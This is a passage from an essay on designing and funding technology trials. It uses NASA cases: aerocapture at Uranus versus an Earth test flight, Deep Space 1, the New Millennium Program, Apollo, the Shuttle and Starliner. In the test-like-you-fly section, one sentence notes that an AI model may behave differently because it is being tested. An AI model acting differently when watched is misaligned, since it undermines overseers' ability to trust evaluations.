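| The controls are too weak in the planet's gases | Medium | Partly: it tests flaps, skirt release and software, but not in those gases or at those speeds | Testing thrusters behind a hypersonic shock wave |
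| Heat soaks through and damages equipment | Medium | Partly: it provides data for heating models | Joint models of the gas flow and the shield |
| The craft misjudges its height above a planet with a blurred edge | Low | No | Better models of how the edge of the atmosphere looks |

An Earth flight helps most with the rows rated medium. The atmosphere, rated high, is unaffected.

Voyager 2 is the only spacecraft to have visited Uranus, in 1986, and Neptune, in 1989. NASA's standard engineering model of Uranus omits winds, because they are unknown, and seasons, although the planet lies on its side and has extreme seasons. Many earlier studies simulated entries under randomly varied conditions and concluded that aerocapture would usually succeed. Dukes and colleagues object that nobody knows how realistic the variation was. They ask whether engineers have been misled because they "implicitly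 believe the models, including uncertainty".

Two earlier missions show that predictions about entering an atmosphere can be wrong. When the Galileo probe entered Jupiter's atmosphere, its heat shield wore away less than expected at the nose and far more along the sides. The probe survived only because its designers had made the shield with a generous margin of extra thickness. Models developed 25 years later still could not reproduce the pattern. At Saturn, the Cassini spacecraft met denser gas on its final plunge than its team had predicted, even after years of observations from orbit. It had kept control on its earlier close passes because the planners had left a 100% margin.

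For Mars and Venus, however, where engineers know the atmosphere well, the team concluded that an Earth flight could bring the complete system to TRL 6, the level at which NASA normally lets a project depend on a new technology. Because the same trial can be relevant to one decision and nearly irrelevant to another, a funder should ask which decision it is paying to improve.

### Where the assessments disagree

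Seven years earlier, Spilker and colleagues had concluded that a science mission could use aerocapture without an end-to-end demonstration first, which looks incompatible with the later conclusion. A journal published a version of their assessment in 2019. They argued that spacecraft had already done harder things. Apollo test flights in the 1960s demonstrated the control needed to dip into Earth's atmosphere, leave and re-enter, and a Chinese craft did the same in 2014. In 2012 the Curiosity rover steered itself at hypersonic speed to a precise landing on Mars, which NASA had approved without a test flight. The core guidance software is also almost the same for every planet, so proving it at one proves it for the others.

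However, the two assessments agree about the value of an Earth flight for Uranus. Spilker and colleagues wanted better atmospheric models, laboratory tests and more work on heat shields, none of which requires a demonstration flight. Spilker was also on the 2023 team.

For Mars and Venus, Spilker and colleagues thought that flying the whole sequence would add little when its parts had flown before, while the 2023 team thought it would open the way to missions. The earlier flights are strong evidence about guidance but weaker evidence about what happens after the craft leaves the atmosphere, because a returning capsule will come down anyway, whereas an aerocapture craft must leave at the right speed, shed its shield and then raise its orbit without help. Dutta and colleagues list shedding the shield and raising the orbit among the steps that an Earth flight would demonstrate.

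The answer also depends on which form of aerocapture is being tested. Girija objects that the 2019 conclusion was based on large craft steered by lift and did not consider small craft with drag skirts in detail. Nobody has used a drag skirt for aerocapture, and Dukes and colleagues say that ground tests cannot adequately reproduce the skirt's heating or release. Spilker and colleagues allowed for flights that test specific subsystems, so a flight to test the skirt would be consistent with their conclusion.

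They also disagree about how much risk remains at Uranus. Spilker and colleagues thought aerocapture there was feasible with modest development, and suggested that designers could handle the uncertain atmosphere by giving the craft more control. The 2023 team doubted that designers could make the margin large enough. More data about Uranus could settle that dispute, but an Earth flight would not supply that data.

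The Langley study by Dutta and colleagues appears to contradict Dukes and colleagues (2023) on heating. Dukes and colleagues say that an Earth flight cannot match the heating of an arrival at an outer planet, or its entry speed of more than 20 km a second. The Langley study compared simulations of an Earth demonstration and a Uranus mission. Its figures are values that 99% of simulated flights would not exceed.

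| | Earth demonstration | Uranus mission |
|---|---|---|
| Speed lost in the atmosphere | 3 km/s | 4.5 km/s |
| Peak heating (watts per cm²) | 480 | 320 |
| Total heat absorbed (kilojoules per cm²) | 70 | 80 |
| Peak deceleration (multiples of Earth gravity) | 3.65 | 1.75 |
| Time in the atmosphere | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

On these figures, the Earth flight would exceed the Uranus mission in peak heating and deceleration, and come close to it in total heat. The two positions can be reconciled because heating depends on the craft as well as the planet. Dukes and colleagues found estimates for Neptune that ranged from about 225 watts per square centimetre to more than 8,000, depending on the design. The Langley demonstrator is a metre across with a nose radius of 25 cm, and a smaller nose radius increases heating at the same speed and atmospheric density. The demonstrator can therefore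 match the heating of at least one Uranus mission without matching its speed.

But a test flight on Earth can match the heating at Uranus and still miss a risk caused by the different gas. Earth's air is mostly nitrogen and oxygen, while Uranus has hydrogen and helium with some methane. Carbon from the methane can combine with nitrogen in the shield and give off intense ultraviolet light, which heats the material below its surface and can make it break off in pieces instead of wearing away gradually. Passing an Earth flight at 480 watts therefore might not show whether the shield would break up this way at 320 watts at Uranus.

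The Langley simulations also give a success rate above 99% at both planets. Engineers can check the atmospheric model for Earth against many measurements, but the Uranus figure is reliable only if the model is accurate, and the study does not test how far the success rate would fall if the atmosphere varied more than expected. The study's table of seven steps needed for aerocapture includes guidance, heat protection and release of the shield, but not knowledge of the atmosphere. A reader who treated the table as a full list of risks would conclude that an Earth flight covers nearly all of them.

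This matters because the main obstacle to aerocapture may be its reputation. According to the scientific survey that sets NASA's planetary priorities for 2023–2032, the technique is ready to use but lies dormant because mission teams competing for money see it as risky. A successful Earth flight would probably change their minds. That is a good reason to fly it for teams planning missions to Mars, but it could also persuade teams planning a mission to Uranus without having tested what is most likely to go wrong there. Dukes and colleagues stress that the outer-planet risks are "not just perceived".

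### What NASA has paid for since

In December 2024, NASA asked companies for information about spacecraft and operations for a possible Earth demonstration (NASA, 2024). In June 2025, it invited them to propose a conceptual design for a mission called ARRIVAL, with a rough cost and schedule (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NASA seeks industry support for aerocapture demo mission in Earth orbit*, 2025). A small satellite inside a metre-wide heat shield would pass once through the atmosphere, steer with lift, enter an orbit about 500 km up and send back its measurements. This is close to the flight that engineers proposed in 2002. Because ARRIVAL steers with lift, it would not test the release of a drag skirt.

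NASA has since given a contract to Inversion, a Californian start-up building Arc, a craft that steers with flaps and is designed to deliver cargo from orbit. The company will study how a similar vehicle could perform aerocapture at Earth. Its chief executive wants to launch a demonstration quickly, but NASA has not committed to a flight, according to Universe Today's *How Inversion and NASA Plan to Unlock Interplanetary Aerocapture*. Payload, a space industry news outlet, describes the award as a study contract and something of a side project for Inversion, which does not expect to fly Arc itself in space before 2027. The contract pays for design work, so the demonstration flight still needs a funder.

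### Choosing an environment

The aerocapture case suggests that people planning any trial should start with the intended use and list everything that could make it fail before they discuss where to test. If they start from an available test site, they will tend to list the risks that the site can reproduce. The intended use also has to be specific. Dukes and colleagues could not compare designs properly because NASA had not chosen a planet, an orbit or a launch date, which is partly why they recommended a reference mission.

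The planners then ask whether each risk depends on the environment and, if so, on which features. A software fault that crashes the guidance computer may appear in any realistic simulation. Heat shield wear depends on the craft's speed and shape and on the gas around it. Sometimes no single site reproduces all the features a risk depends on. For example, an Earth flight can test the controls listed in the table in hypersonic flow but not in hydrogen. It helps to record the relevant features as well as the site, because "tested in flight" can hide that the flight lacked the one condition that mattered.

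The timing of a trial can affect which conditions it tests. Uranus takes 84 years to orbit the sun, so a spacecraft launched today would arrive in a different season from Voyager 2. Forty years of telescope observations of Jupiter revealed temperature cycles lasting 4 to 14 years that seem unconnected with its seasons. A short trial, even in the right place, would have captured only one point in those cycles.

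For each risk that depends on the environment, the planners look for the cheapest setting that reproduces the relevant feature. They will often need several settings, some of which will not involve flying the technology. For the outer planets, the 2023 team recommended ground tests of shield materials in hydrogen and helium. It knew of only one such test. To study the atmosphere, it recommended more telescope observations and a probe released from an orbiter. Spilker and colleagues had suggested sending small pathfinder craft ahead to sample the atmosphere and radio back what they found, so that the main craft could adjust its approach.

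A trial in the real environment can also miss the risks that matter. A probe falling into Uranus would measure the right gases, but only at one place and on one day. It would barely test the controls, because it would not need to steer back out of the atmosphere. An orbiter could measure how the atmosphere varies over much of the planet, but it would not be exposed to the heat of entry. Together they would cover most of what an Earth flight leaves out, but they would be expensive. If no affordable trial tests the main risk, the decision-maker can pay for a larger safety margin, choose an easier first use, such as Mars or Saturn's moon Titan, or knowingly accept the risk.

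The last step is to state what the trial did not test. If a trial report lists only successes, readers may assume that everything else was tested too.

### Test like you fly

Spaceflight engineers have a rule called "test like you fly", which means making a test resemble the mission as closely as possible in its equipment, operations and surroundings. A companion rule, "test what you fly", means testing the actual hardware and software that will be used. Nobody can follow either rule completely, so Gill, Gurecki and colleagues, in *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, propose a way for NASA's Artemis programme, which aims to return astronauts to the Moon, to track where its tests depart from these rules.

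For every planned test, engineers compare the set-up with the mission and write an "exception" for each difference. They assess what problems the difference could hide and how it might endanger the crew or the mission, then propose ways to reduce the risk. Programme managers decide whether to accept the remaining risk. All the exceptions are kept in a single searchable database, so that the people who approve the launch can see them together. Gill and colleagues want this done while there is still time to change the tests. They write that NASA programmes have often recorded and accepted these differences only at the end, when little time or money was left to address them.

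Past failures show how different the gaps can be.

- The surroundings differed. Before the Space Shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, the coldest launch had been at 53°F. On the morning of the accident engineers measured 25°F on one booster and 8°F on the other, and no test had covered such temperatures.
- The sequence differed. Boeing tested the software for its Starliner capsule in separate pieces instead of running the whole journey from launch to docking. In 2019, on its first flight to the International Space Station, the capsule could not dock.
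- The hardware differed. Technicians plugged damaged tubes in a Shuttle engine with pins and did not fire the engine again before its next mission, when a pin came loose and damaged the nozzle. In ground tests 19 pins had come out, 18 of them during the first firing, so a single firing would very probably have exposed the fault.

More realistic tests can also reveal mistakes in less realistic ones. Before launching the space station's American laboratory, engineers ran it through typical working days with its systems powered up together, and the main computers crashed. They traced the fault to the software laboratory on the ground, which had simulated the traffic between the computers inaccurately, and corrected the software before launch.

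The rule has limits that more effort will not always overcome. Some conditions cannot be reproduced on the ground, and some equipment is too large or too fragile to assemble under Earth's gravity. Some tests would also take too long. The joints that turn the space station's solar panels had to last 30 years, but NASA had neither the time nor the money for a test that long, and there was no accepted way to speed one up. In 2007 the joints became so stiff that operators had to stop them. Unlike a mechanical part, an AI model may also behave differently because it is being tested.

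The hardest limit is that engineers can imitate only the flight conditions they know. Gill and colleagues point out that only a heavily instrumented flight of the same design on the same mission would reveal those conditions exactly. Without one, engineers extrapolate from other flights and add a margin for error. They can draw on many flights at Earth or Mars, but on only one flyby of Uranus, in 1986. The exception for an Earth aerocapture trial should therefore say that it did not test the shield in hydrogen and helium, the controls at Uranus entry speed, or the craft's ability to cope with the real Uranus atmosphere. It should also say that nobody yet knows how much that atmosphere varies.

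## Paying for trials that no single project will fund

A trial that reproduces the right conditions still needs funding. An aerocapture flight was proposed in 2002, but none of the missions that could have benefited from it paid for it.

Each mission has a good reason not to pay for a trial that would benefit them all. Suppose a flight demonstration costs $60 million and would save each of six later missions $20 million. Together they would save $120 million, twice the cost of the flight, but no single mission would spend $60 million to save $20 million. If one paid anyway, the other five would each save $20 million without contributing. Every mission does best when another pays, but if they all wait, none of them saves anything.

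Competition between missions makes waiting even more attractive. NASA chooses many of its smaller science missions from competing proposals that must fit under a cost cap. Hsu's *Space Exploration on a Budget Balances Risk and Innovation* describes teams that relied on equipment from past missions because a $425 million cap left little room to develop and test anything new. The National Research Council's *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) adds that such a mission would have spent less than 2% of its cap by the time NASA made its final choice. Under a $425 million cap, that is less than $8.5 million, which can pay for laboratory work but not for a flight like Deep Space 1.

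The council also found that a team faced little or no penalty for an unrealistic cost estimate if it stayed under the cap. Competition therefore discourages new technology mainly when a team is honest about what it will cost. A team can choose proven equipment, or it can propose something new and underestimate the work. Either way, nobody tests the new technology before a mission depends on it.

### The New Millennium Program

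NASA created the New Millennium Program in 1995 to pay for these first flights from a shared budget. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California managed it for three NASA offices. JPL's *Bold New Space Flight Technologies in Review For 21st Century* (1995) compares the planned flights to a carmaker's test track.

The choice of technologies came before the choice of missions. JPL wrote to 300 organisations and received more than 230 proposals to join development teams in five areas, including spacecraft autonomy, communications and miniature instruments. Scientists, mission planners and technologists then combined the proposals into mission concepts, and NASA headquarters decided which to fly. When the first study of Deep Space 1 began, 39 months before launch, its engineers knew only that it would test an ion engine and other technologies still to be chosen.

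Each project had strict limits on cost and time. NASA budgeted $152 million for Deep Space 1 and wanted it to show that a mission could cost nearly half as much as other recent ones. JPL's *Deep Space 1* lists a final cost of $149.7 million, including $94.8 million for development, $43.5 million for the launch, $7.7 million for operations and $3.7 million for science.

The definition of success allowed some technologies to fail. The team had to test five named technologies and any three of another six. A twelfth, an instrument for measuring charged particles, did not count toward success because six weeks before launch nobody knew whether it would be ready.

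The ion engine's first run lasted about four and a half minutes before it shut itself down, and engineers could not restart it that day. Rayman and colleagues think a speck of contamination had caused a short circuit between the engine's two electrified grids. Over the next two weeks, the changing temperature altered the gap between the grids, and the engine then started normally. It started every time after that, and its thrust stayed within 2% of the prediction. On a science mission, those two weeks would have put the whole project in doubt, but this team was flying the engine partly to find such faults.

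Sensors on Deep Space 1 also recorded less contamination from the ion engine's exhaust than ground tests had suggested. Scientists had worried that the exhaust would dirty instruments and disturb their measurements. The radio worked normally even when its signal passed through the exhaust.

JPL lists all twelve technologies as successfully tested, meaning that the tests showed how well each one worked, even when the results were bad. The new camera's ultraviolet channel never returned usable data, and stray light spoiled some of the camera's other images. Rayman and colleagues traced the stray light to the way the camera was mounted and thought later missions could easily avoid the problem.

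The other missions varied widely in form. The table draws mainly on Tillman's history, *NASA's New Millennium Program*.

| Mission | Launch | How it flew | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 2 | 1999 | Passenger on Mars Polar Lander | Probes that hit Mars at speed and bury themselves | Lost on arrival |
| Earth Observing 1 | 2000 | Its own satellite | A new imager for mapping land | Worked; the satellite ran for almost 17 years |
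| Space Technology 5 | 2006 | Three very small satellites | Miniature thrusters, radios and electronics | Flew as planned |
| Space Technology 6 | 2004 and 2006 | Software sent to Earth Observing 1; a compass on another satellite | Software that chooses what to observe; a device that finds a craft's orientation | Both worked |
| Space Technology 7 | 2015 | Passenger on Europe's LISA Pathfinder | Very precise control of a spacecraft's position | Worked, six years after the programme ended |

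Tillman counts all six missions, including Deep Space 1, as successes. But losing a test craft is useful only if engineers can find the cause, and they never received a signal from the Deep Space 2 probes. Deep Space 1, by contrast, carried a set of sensors whose main job was to record the ion engine's effects on the spacecraft. A funder who accepts a high chance of failure should therefore insist on equipment that can report a failure, even if this means testing fewer technologies.

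### Who used the results

Dawn, which NASA launched in 2007, visited the asteroid Vesta and the dwarf planet Ceres using the kind of ion engine that Deep Space 1 had proved. In *Deep Space 1*, Tillman also traces three of the other technologies to later missions. Deep Impact and Stardust used the navigation software to find their comets. New Horizons, on its way to Pluto, used a system that sends a simple tone to tell operators whether the craft needs attention. The Kepler space telescope carried the compact radio.

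So later missions are known to have used four of the twelve technologies. The flight cost about $12.5 million for each technology tested, or about $37 million for each of those four. The second figure is probably too high, because other users may have gone unrecorded and a discouraging result can also save money.

Lists of the missions that benefited from a programme can also overstate its influence. Tillman names the Saturn probe Cassini as a user of the compact radio, but Cassini left Earth a year before Deep Space 1. She also lists LISA Pathfinder as a beneficiary, although it carried one of the programme's own tests. An agency that wants to know whether its demonstrations are worth funding should ask the team behind each later project what it adopted and what it would have done without the demonstration.

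### Why the money stopped

Congress eliminated the programme's funding in the 2009 budget, after the White House had proposed a cut. The President's budget for that year, in its chapter *National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (2008), proposed moving $54 million from the programme "due to its limited results" to more effective ways of developing satellite technology and instruments. The programme's total budget in 2008 was $25.8 million, about 0.15% of NASA's, so the $54 million was probably money NASA had planned to spend on future flights.

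The White House had some grounds for its position. The programme's first three missions flew within about two years, but its next dedicated spacecraft did not fly until 2006. NASA had cancelled several other missions, including a comet lander and a satellite for measuring winds, and had lost Deep Space 2.

But that judgment came before most of the benefit could show. Dawn launched nine years after Deep Space 1, and when the White House published its budget, Dawn had been in flight for only a few months and had not yet reached an asteroid. The savings from a successful demonstration also come from problems avoided on later missions, so they don't appear in the demonstration's own budget.

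The programme also competed for money with missions that had more obvious supporters. In *Statement of S. Alan Stern* (2008), the head of NASA's science directorate told a House subcommittee that the same budget request would start seven new science missions. Each answered a priority scientists had already agreed on. The missions that might have used the next round of New Millennium technologies had no teams yet to defend them. Mark Udall, who chaired the subcommittee, supported the new missions but doubted that NASA could sustain them. Satellite Today's *NASA Science Missions Short Of Funds* (2008) reports his warning that without more money overall, one mission could advance only by taking money from another.

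Stern also told the subcommittee that growing costs on missions in development were arguably the root cause of the imbalance in NASA's science programme. The administration was cutting a programme meant to remove one source of that growth.

### Cheaper ways to fly

The launch took 29% of Deep Space 1's budget, so sharing a rocket is an obvious way to save money. JPL's *New Millennium Program* describes two ways to do this. A spacecraft can be built to test several technologies together, or an experiment can travel as a secondary payload on a mission with another purpose. A secondary payload saves most of the launch cost but must follow the main mission's route and timetable. The cheapest trials need no new hardware in space. For example, NASA sent Space Technology 6's self-directing software to Earth Observing 1 when that satellite had already been in orbit for more than three years.

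Another way to fund a trial is to find a partner who needs the same flight. The US missile defence agency of the time wanted to test a solar array that used lenses to concentrate sunlight, and Deep Space 1 needed a powerful array to run its engine, so the array flew on that mission. This added risk, because the spacecraft's batteries would last only a few hours and the untested array had to work almost at once.

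Four more recent trials were small enough, or separate enough from the main mission, that NASA could afford to lose them.

- MarCO was a pair of briefcase-sized spacecraft that flew to Mars alongside the InSight lander in 2018 and relayed its signals during the landing. They cost $18.5 million, about an eighth as much as Deep Space 1, and proved that such small craft could work that far from Earth. Girija later used their cost in pricing a Mars aerocapture trial.
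- CAPSTONE, launched in 2022, was the first spacecraft to fly the elongated lunar orbit that NASA had chosen for its planned Gateway station. The station's planners were its intended users.
- LOFTID was an inflatable heat shield six metres across. It travelled with a weather satellite in 2022 and survived re-entry from Earth orbit. United Launch Alliance, the rocket company that was NASA's partner in the test, hoped to recover used engines with the same design.
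- Ingenuity, a small helicopter, rode to Mars under the Perseverance rover. NASA planned up to five flights, and the helicopter made 72 between 2021 and 2024. In 2022 NASA added two similar helicopters to its plan for bringing Martian samples to Earth.

All four worked, so they are a poor guide to how often cheap flights fail. SpaceNews reports a fuller history of NASA's Class D small satellites, missions that accept more risk and cost no more than $150 million. Charles Norton, JPL's deputy chief technologist, recalled "a lot of failures" at the beginning, but later missions did much better. In 2018 two of them, TEMPEST-D and RainCube, left the International Space Station minutes apart and together mapped a typhoon in three dimensions.

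A NASA study of recent successes attributed them to small teams, commercial parts and less paperwork. On larger missions, developers may stop work for up to four months to make all the documents consistent before a review. The study looked for what successful missions had done, so it cannot show whether the early missions that failed had done the same things. It also reports that managers of small missions sometimes launch before finding the cause of a known fault, and deal with the fault in flight. This keeps the mission on schedule, but if the fault is in the technology on trial, its cause may be the most useful thing the trial could reveal.

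NASA now also offers standard vehicles for other people's tests. NASA's *Rapid Flight Demonstration* describes R5, a series of satellites made largely from commercial parts. Each is about the size of a large shoebox, and half of it is available for the technology being tested. A second vehicle, HyperSTEP, is a reusable craft for testing heat shields and guidance at more than five times the speed of sound. It has been through wind-tunnel and ballistic tests on the ground, and short flights are to follow. NASA calls both vehicles cheap but gives no prices.

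The Space Review's *Selecting from the flight demonstration spectrum* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a model less than about a quarter the size of the real aircraft or launch vehicle gives little information about it. Even a quarter-size model usually covers only a small part of the conditions the full vehicle will meet.

### Whether immature technology causes overruns

The main financial argument for funding trials is that missions overrun their budgets when they start with technology that is not ready. The National Research Council reviewed earlier studies of NASA science missions and concluded that unready technology was one cause of overruns. In one study of 40 missions, 83% cost more than their first estimate, even though the estimates included reserves.

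The best comparison in that study is between competed and directed missions. NASA chooses competed missions from rival proposals while their designs and instruments are much less mature. It assigns directed missions itself and usually has time to remove more of the technical risk before committing to a design.

| | Competed missions | Directed missions |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the study | 22 | 18 |
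| Average first estimate | $90 million | $296 million |
| Average cost growth beyond reserves | $23 million (25%) | $44 million (15%) |
| Average delay beyond reserves | 10 months (23%) | 13 months (21%) |

The difference in cost growth fits the idea that immature technology raises costs. But late technology should also delay missions, and the delays hardly differ. Among the 14 missions with the largest overruns, the competed ones slipped much further than the others, by 45% against 22%, but only five of the 14 were competed.

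Mission size is another possible explanation. Competed missions tend to be small, and the ten smallest missions in the study overran by 48%, while the ten with the highest initial cost estimates overran by 15%. That gap is wider than the one between competed and directed missions. A fault that costs $10 million to fix is a larger share of a smaller budget. The study compared types of mission and did not measure how ready each technology was, so it cannot separate the effect of readiness from the effect of size.

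Selection effects could also exaggerate the link between immature technology and overruns. NASA projects that need such technology are often difficult in other ways, with heavier spacecraft, more complicated instruments or unfamiliar destinations, and might have overrun even with proven parts. But a study of missions that went ahead can also understate the link, because it leaves out any whose technology was so far from ready that NASA never approved them.

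A single project can account for much of the average cost growth reported in this field. GAO's 2010 assessment, which the council cites, found average cost growth of $121 million across ten NASA projects. The Mars Science Laboratory accounted for $662 million, more than half of the total, and the other nine averaged about $61 million. The James Webb Space Telescope's cost had risen by about $1.5 billion by 2009, but the assessment recorded no growth for it because NASA had reset its official budget that year. A funder should check the starting estimate behind any overrun figure before accepting it.

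Immature technology is one cause of overruns, but nobody has shown from these figures how much of the average overrun a trial would remove. Even if a trial removed all of it, a flight as expensive as Deep Space 1 would have to help six or seven competed missions, or three or four directed ones, to pay for itself through lower overruns alone. If several technologies shared a flight at $12.5 million each, testing one would pay for itself by removing about half the average overrun of one competed mission. A trial is much easier to justify when several technologies share the flight, or when it protects a mission far more expensive than the average.

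A National Academies committee argued in 2017 that NASA should spend enough at the start of a mission to bring every system above TRL 6 by the preliminary design review, rather than control costs by avoiding risky missions. The committee saw this early spending as a way to discover the mission's true cost while managers could still respond to it, not as an added cost.

### Getting proven technology into use

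A technically successful demonstration can still change nothing. The Space Review notes that experimental demonstration vehicles rarely lead directly to the final system. Their builders save money by using existing parts, so performance falls short, and opponents cite the shortfall as evidence against the idea. The DC-X, a small rocket that took off and landed vertically in the 1990s, never became the reusable spacecraft its backers wanted. SpaceX and Blue Origin appear to have used some of its lessons, but many years later and outside the agency that funded it.

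Funders can make adoption more likely by finding a user before the flight. They can ask a mission team to help set the test conditions and to state what result would persuade it to adopt the technology. If no team will do so, the funder has learned, before paying for a flight, that demand may be weak. Funders should not always require a user, since a promising technology may lack one because nobody has flown it.

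Adopting a proven technology can also be dangerous when the new use differs from the old one. NASA wanted to land the rovers Spirit and Opportunity with the airbags that had worked for Mars Pathfinder. But the rovers were heavier, the landing system failed in ground tests, and engineers had to redesign and retest it at the last minute. Bruce Banerdt, a planetary scientist at JPL, told Hsu that inherited technology often takes a mission into "what looks like benign territory but what is nonetheless untested territory". A demonstration report should therefore state the limits within which the result holds, such as the heaviest load or highest temperature tested, so that later teams know when they have exceeded them.

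Protecting the budget is harder. The National Research Council proposed including some of the money in each competed mission's budget. After choosing a winner, NASA would spend up to 5% of the mission's target cost on its riskiest technology before committing to the rest. For a $425 million mission, that is about $21 million, slightly more than MarCO cost. The technology would already have a user, and NASA could stop the mission without having wasted much. But the team would fund only the tests its own mission needed, with no reason to test a version that suited anyone else.

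A central programme can serve many missions, which is why the planetary survey for 2023–2032 calls for another programme like New Millennium. To last longer than its predecessor, a new programme would need a commitment covering several flights, since the first benefits may take a decade to appear. It would also need users who will defend it when the budget is short. One way to get both is for the central programme to pay for the flight and for the first mission that adopts the technology to contribute what it would otherwise have spent on reducing its own risk.

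## Ordering trials before crewed spaceflight and acting on their results

Once a trial is funded, someone has to decide when to run it relative to other trials and how to respond to a bad result. NASA's crewed programmes illustrate both decisions well, because the agency usually tested a new spacecraft in several steps before a crew depended on it. Apollo, the Space Shuttle, Boeing's Starliner capsule and Artemis differed in which steps they took and how they responded to surprises.

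### Apollo

NASA's plan for landing on the Moon required two spacecraft to dock in lunar orbit. If they failed to dock, the astronauts returning from the surface could not get home. When NASA chose this plan in 1962, nobody had ever docked two spacecraft, so the agency practised in Earth orbit with Gemini, a two-seat capsule that carried crews on ten flights in 1965 and 1966. Gemini 8 made the first docking in March 1966, and about half an hour later a stuck thruster sent the joined craft into a spin. The same fault could have killed the crew in lunar orbit, but Gemini 8 was close to Earth, and its crew undocked, stopped the spin with a separate set of thrusters and landed in the Pacific the same day.

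Gemini also showed that working outside a spacecraft was harder than NASA had expected. Several astronauts exhausted themselves because they had nothing to brace against. NASA added handholds and foot restraints and began training crews underwater. On the last flight, Buzz Aldrin worked outside for two hours without trouble.

NASA took much larger steps with the Saturn V rocket. Its designers, led by Wernher von Braun, had planned to fly the first stage with dummy stages on top, then add the real ones over later flights. George Mueller took charge of crewed spaceflight in 1963, when an internal review put NASA's chance of reaching the Moon by the end of the decade at about one in ten. He ordered what he called "all-up" testing, in which every stage would be working and a real spacecraft would be on top from the first launch.

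Mueller argued that a rocket with dummy stages is a different vehicle from the one that will carry people, so engineers learn little from its flights about how the whole rocket behaves. All-up testing also tries out the later stages sooner. Suppose each of three stages has a 90% chance of working. The third stage then has an 81% chance of firing on the first flight under Mueller's plan, whereas under the step-by-step plan it does not fire until the third flight at the earliest. However, an early failure in all-up testing destroys more hardware, and engineers have to look for its cause among many new parts. Mueller could accept that because engineers had already fired each stage on the ground and the first flights carried no crew.

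| Flight | Crew aboard | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 4, November 1967 | No | Complete Saturn V; heat shield at close to lunar-return speed |
| Apollo 5, January 1968 | No | Lunar module's engines, in Earth orbit |
| Apollo 6, April 1968 | No | Second Saturn V flight |
| Apollo 7, October 1968 | Yes | Command module with a crew, in Earth orbit |
| Apollo 8, December 1968 | Yes | Saturn V with a crew; lunar orbit |
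| Apollo 9, March 1969 | Yes | Lunar module with a crew, in Earth orbit |
| Apollo 10, May 1969 | Yes | Lunar module down to about 15 km above the Moon |
| Apollo 11, July 1969 | Yes | Landing |

On the uncrewed Apollo 6 flight, the Saturn V shook violently, two second-stage engines stopped early and the third stage would not restart. Engineers traced part of the trouble to a fuel pipe that had passed its ground tests. In those tests, frost had built up on the cold pipe and damped its vibration. No frost formed in space, and the pipe shook until it broke. Engineers reproduced the break in a vacuum chamber and redesigned the pipe. NASA then put a crew on the next Saturn V without repeating the uncrewed flight.

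That crew flew Apollo 8 to the Moon without a lunar module because the module was late. When an oxygen tank burst on Apollo 13 in 1970, the astronauts survived on their lunar module's supplies, a backup the Apollo 8 crew would not have had. The sequence's success doesn't prove every step was prudent.

Apollo 9 was more cautious. Two astronauts flew the lunar module for six hours, up to about 180 km from the command module. The lunar module had no heat shield, so they had to dock again to get home, but the astronaut in the command module could have come to get them. The flight let NASA find out whether the two craft worked together before it depended on them at the Moon. Universe Today's *Artemis III* claims that without Apollo 9 there would have been no Apollo 11, though nobody can check that.

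The programme's worst accident happened during a ground test. In January 1967 three astronauts died in a launch rehearsal when fire spread through a capsule filled with pure oxygen. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel. Congress responded by creating the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which has advised NASA and Congress on safety since 1968.

### The Space Shuttle

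NASA began testing the Shuttle in the air in 1977. Five times, a modified Boeing 747 carried a test orbiter called Enterprise aloft and released it, and two pilots glided it to a landing. On the last landing, the craft bounced and rocked from side to side because delays in the control system led the pilot to overcorrect. Engineers studied the problem on another aircraft and changed the Shuttle's software before its first spaceflight.

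The glide tests covered only the last few minutes of a mission. For the rest, NASA relied on ground tests, and in April 1981 it launched the Shuttle into orbit for the first time with John Young and Robert Crippen aboard. It had never put people on the first flight of a new launch vehicle. NASA had designed the orbiter around its pilots, and some actions, such as lowering the landing gear, needed someone in the cockpit. Automating them would have taken time and money that the programme lacked. NASA also believed that a crew could save the craft from faults that an autopilot could not handle. But an uncrewed flight was technically possible. In 1988 the Soviet Union's similar shuttle, Buran, orbited the Earth and landed with nobody aboard.

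At launch, the pressure wave from the Shuttle's boosters was much stronger than engineers had predicted, and it pushed a control flap beyond its intended range. Young later said he would have ejected if he had known about the flap. Before the second flight, NASA changed the launch pad's water system to absorb the wave.

In the 1980s, Shuttle managers put the chance of losing a vehicle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers tended to say about 1 in 100. As the programme ended, NASA analysts recalculated the risk for the early flights using everything that had gone wrong since, and got roughly 1 in 10. They put the risk for the last flights at about 1 in 90. NASA lost two vehicles in 135 Shuttle flights.

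An uncrewed first flight might not have exposed the managers' error, since a vehicle with a 1-in-10 chance of disaster survives its first flight nine times out of ten. But instruments on board would have recorded the pressure wave, and the test would have put nobody in danger.

### Starliner

Starliner's uncrewed trial in December 2019 revealed serious faults. The capsule read the time from its rocket too early, set its clock wrong by eleven hours and used up the fuel it needed to reach the International Space Station. While it was in orbit, engineers searched the rest of the software and found an error that could have made a discarded section strike the capsule before re-entry. They corrected it within hours. Boeing, which had a fixed-price contract, set aside $410 million, largely to pay for a second uncrewed flight.

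On the second flight, in May 2022, several thrusters shut down on the way to the station, but others took over, and the capsule docked and landed safely. In June 2024 Starliner carried two astronauts. As it approached the station, it lost five thrusters and, briefly, some of its ability to steer, but the crew managed to dock. After months of argument, NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts spent nine months on the station before returning in a SpaceX capsule.

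The safety panel's report on 2025 criticised both the preparation and the response. According to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, the panel found that Boeing and NASA had not fully validated the system before launch and lacked a true "iron bird", a ground rig that runs the real hardware and software together. It also found that the contract had made it harder for NASA to assert its responsibility for the crew's safety. NASA was buying a transport service, although the vehicle was still in development.

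The panel especially criticized NASA for not declaring a mishap or a "high-visibility close call", which would have settled who was in charge under NASA's rules. Panel member Charlie Precourt said that for several months people were unsure who the real decision-maker was, according to SpaceNews' *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans*. He added that the panel had not examined why the thrusters failed, so its findings concern how NASA managed the problem. In February 2026 NASA published its own investigation and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

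The panel wants NASA's rules to require a prompt declaration after any event that affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft. Setting this decision rule in advance matters most when a flight ends well enough for people to disagree about whether anything went wrong.

### A damaged heat shield on Artemis I

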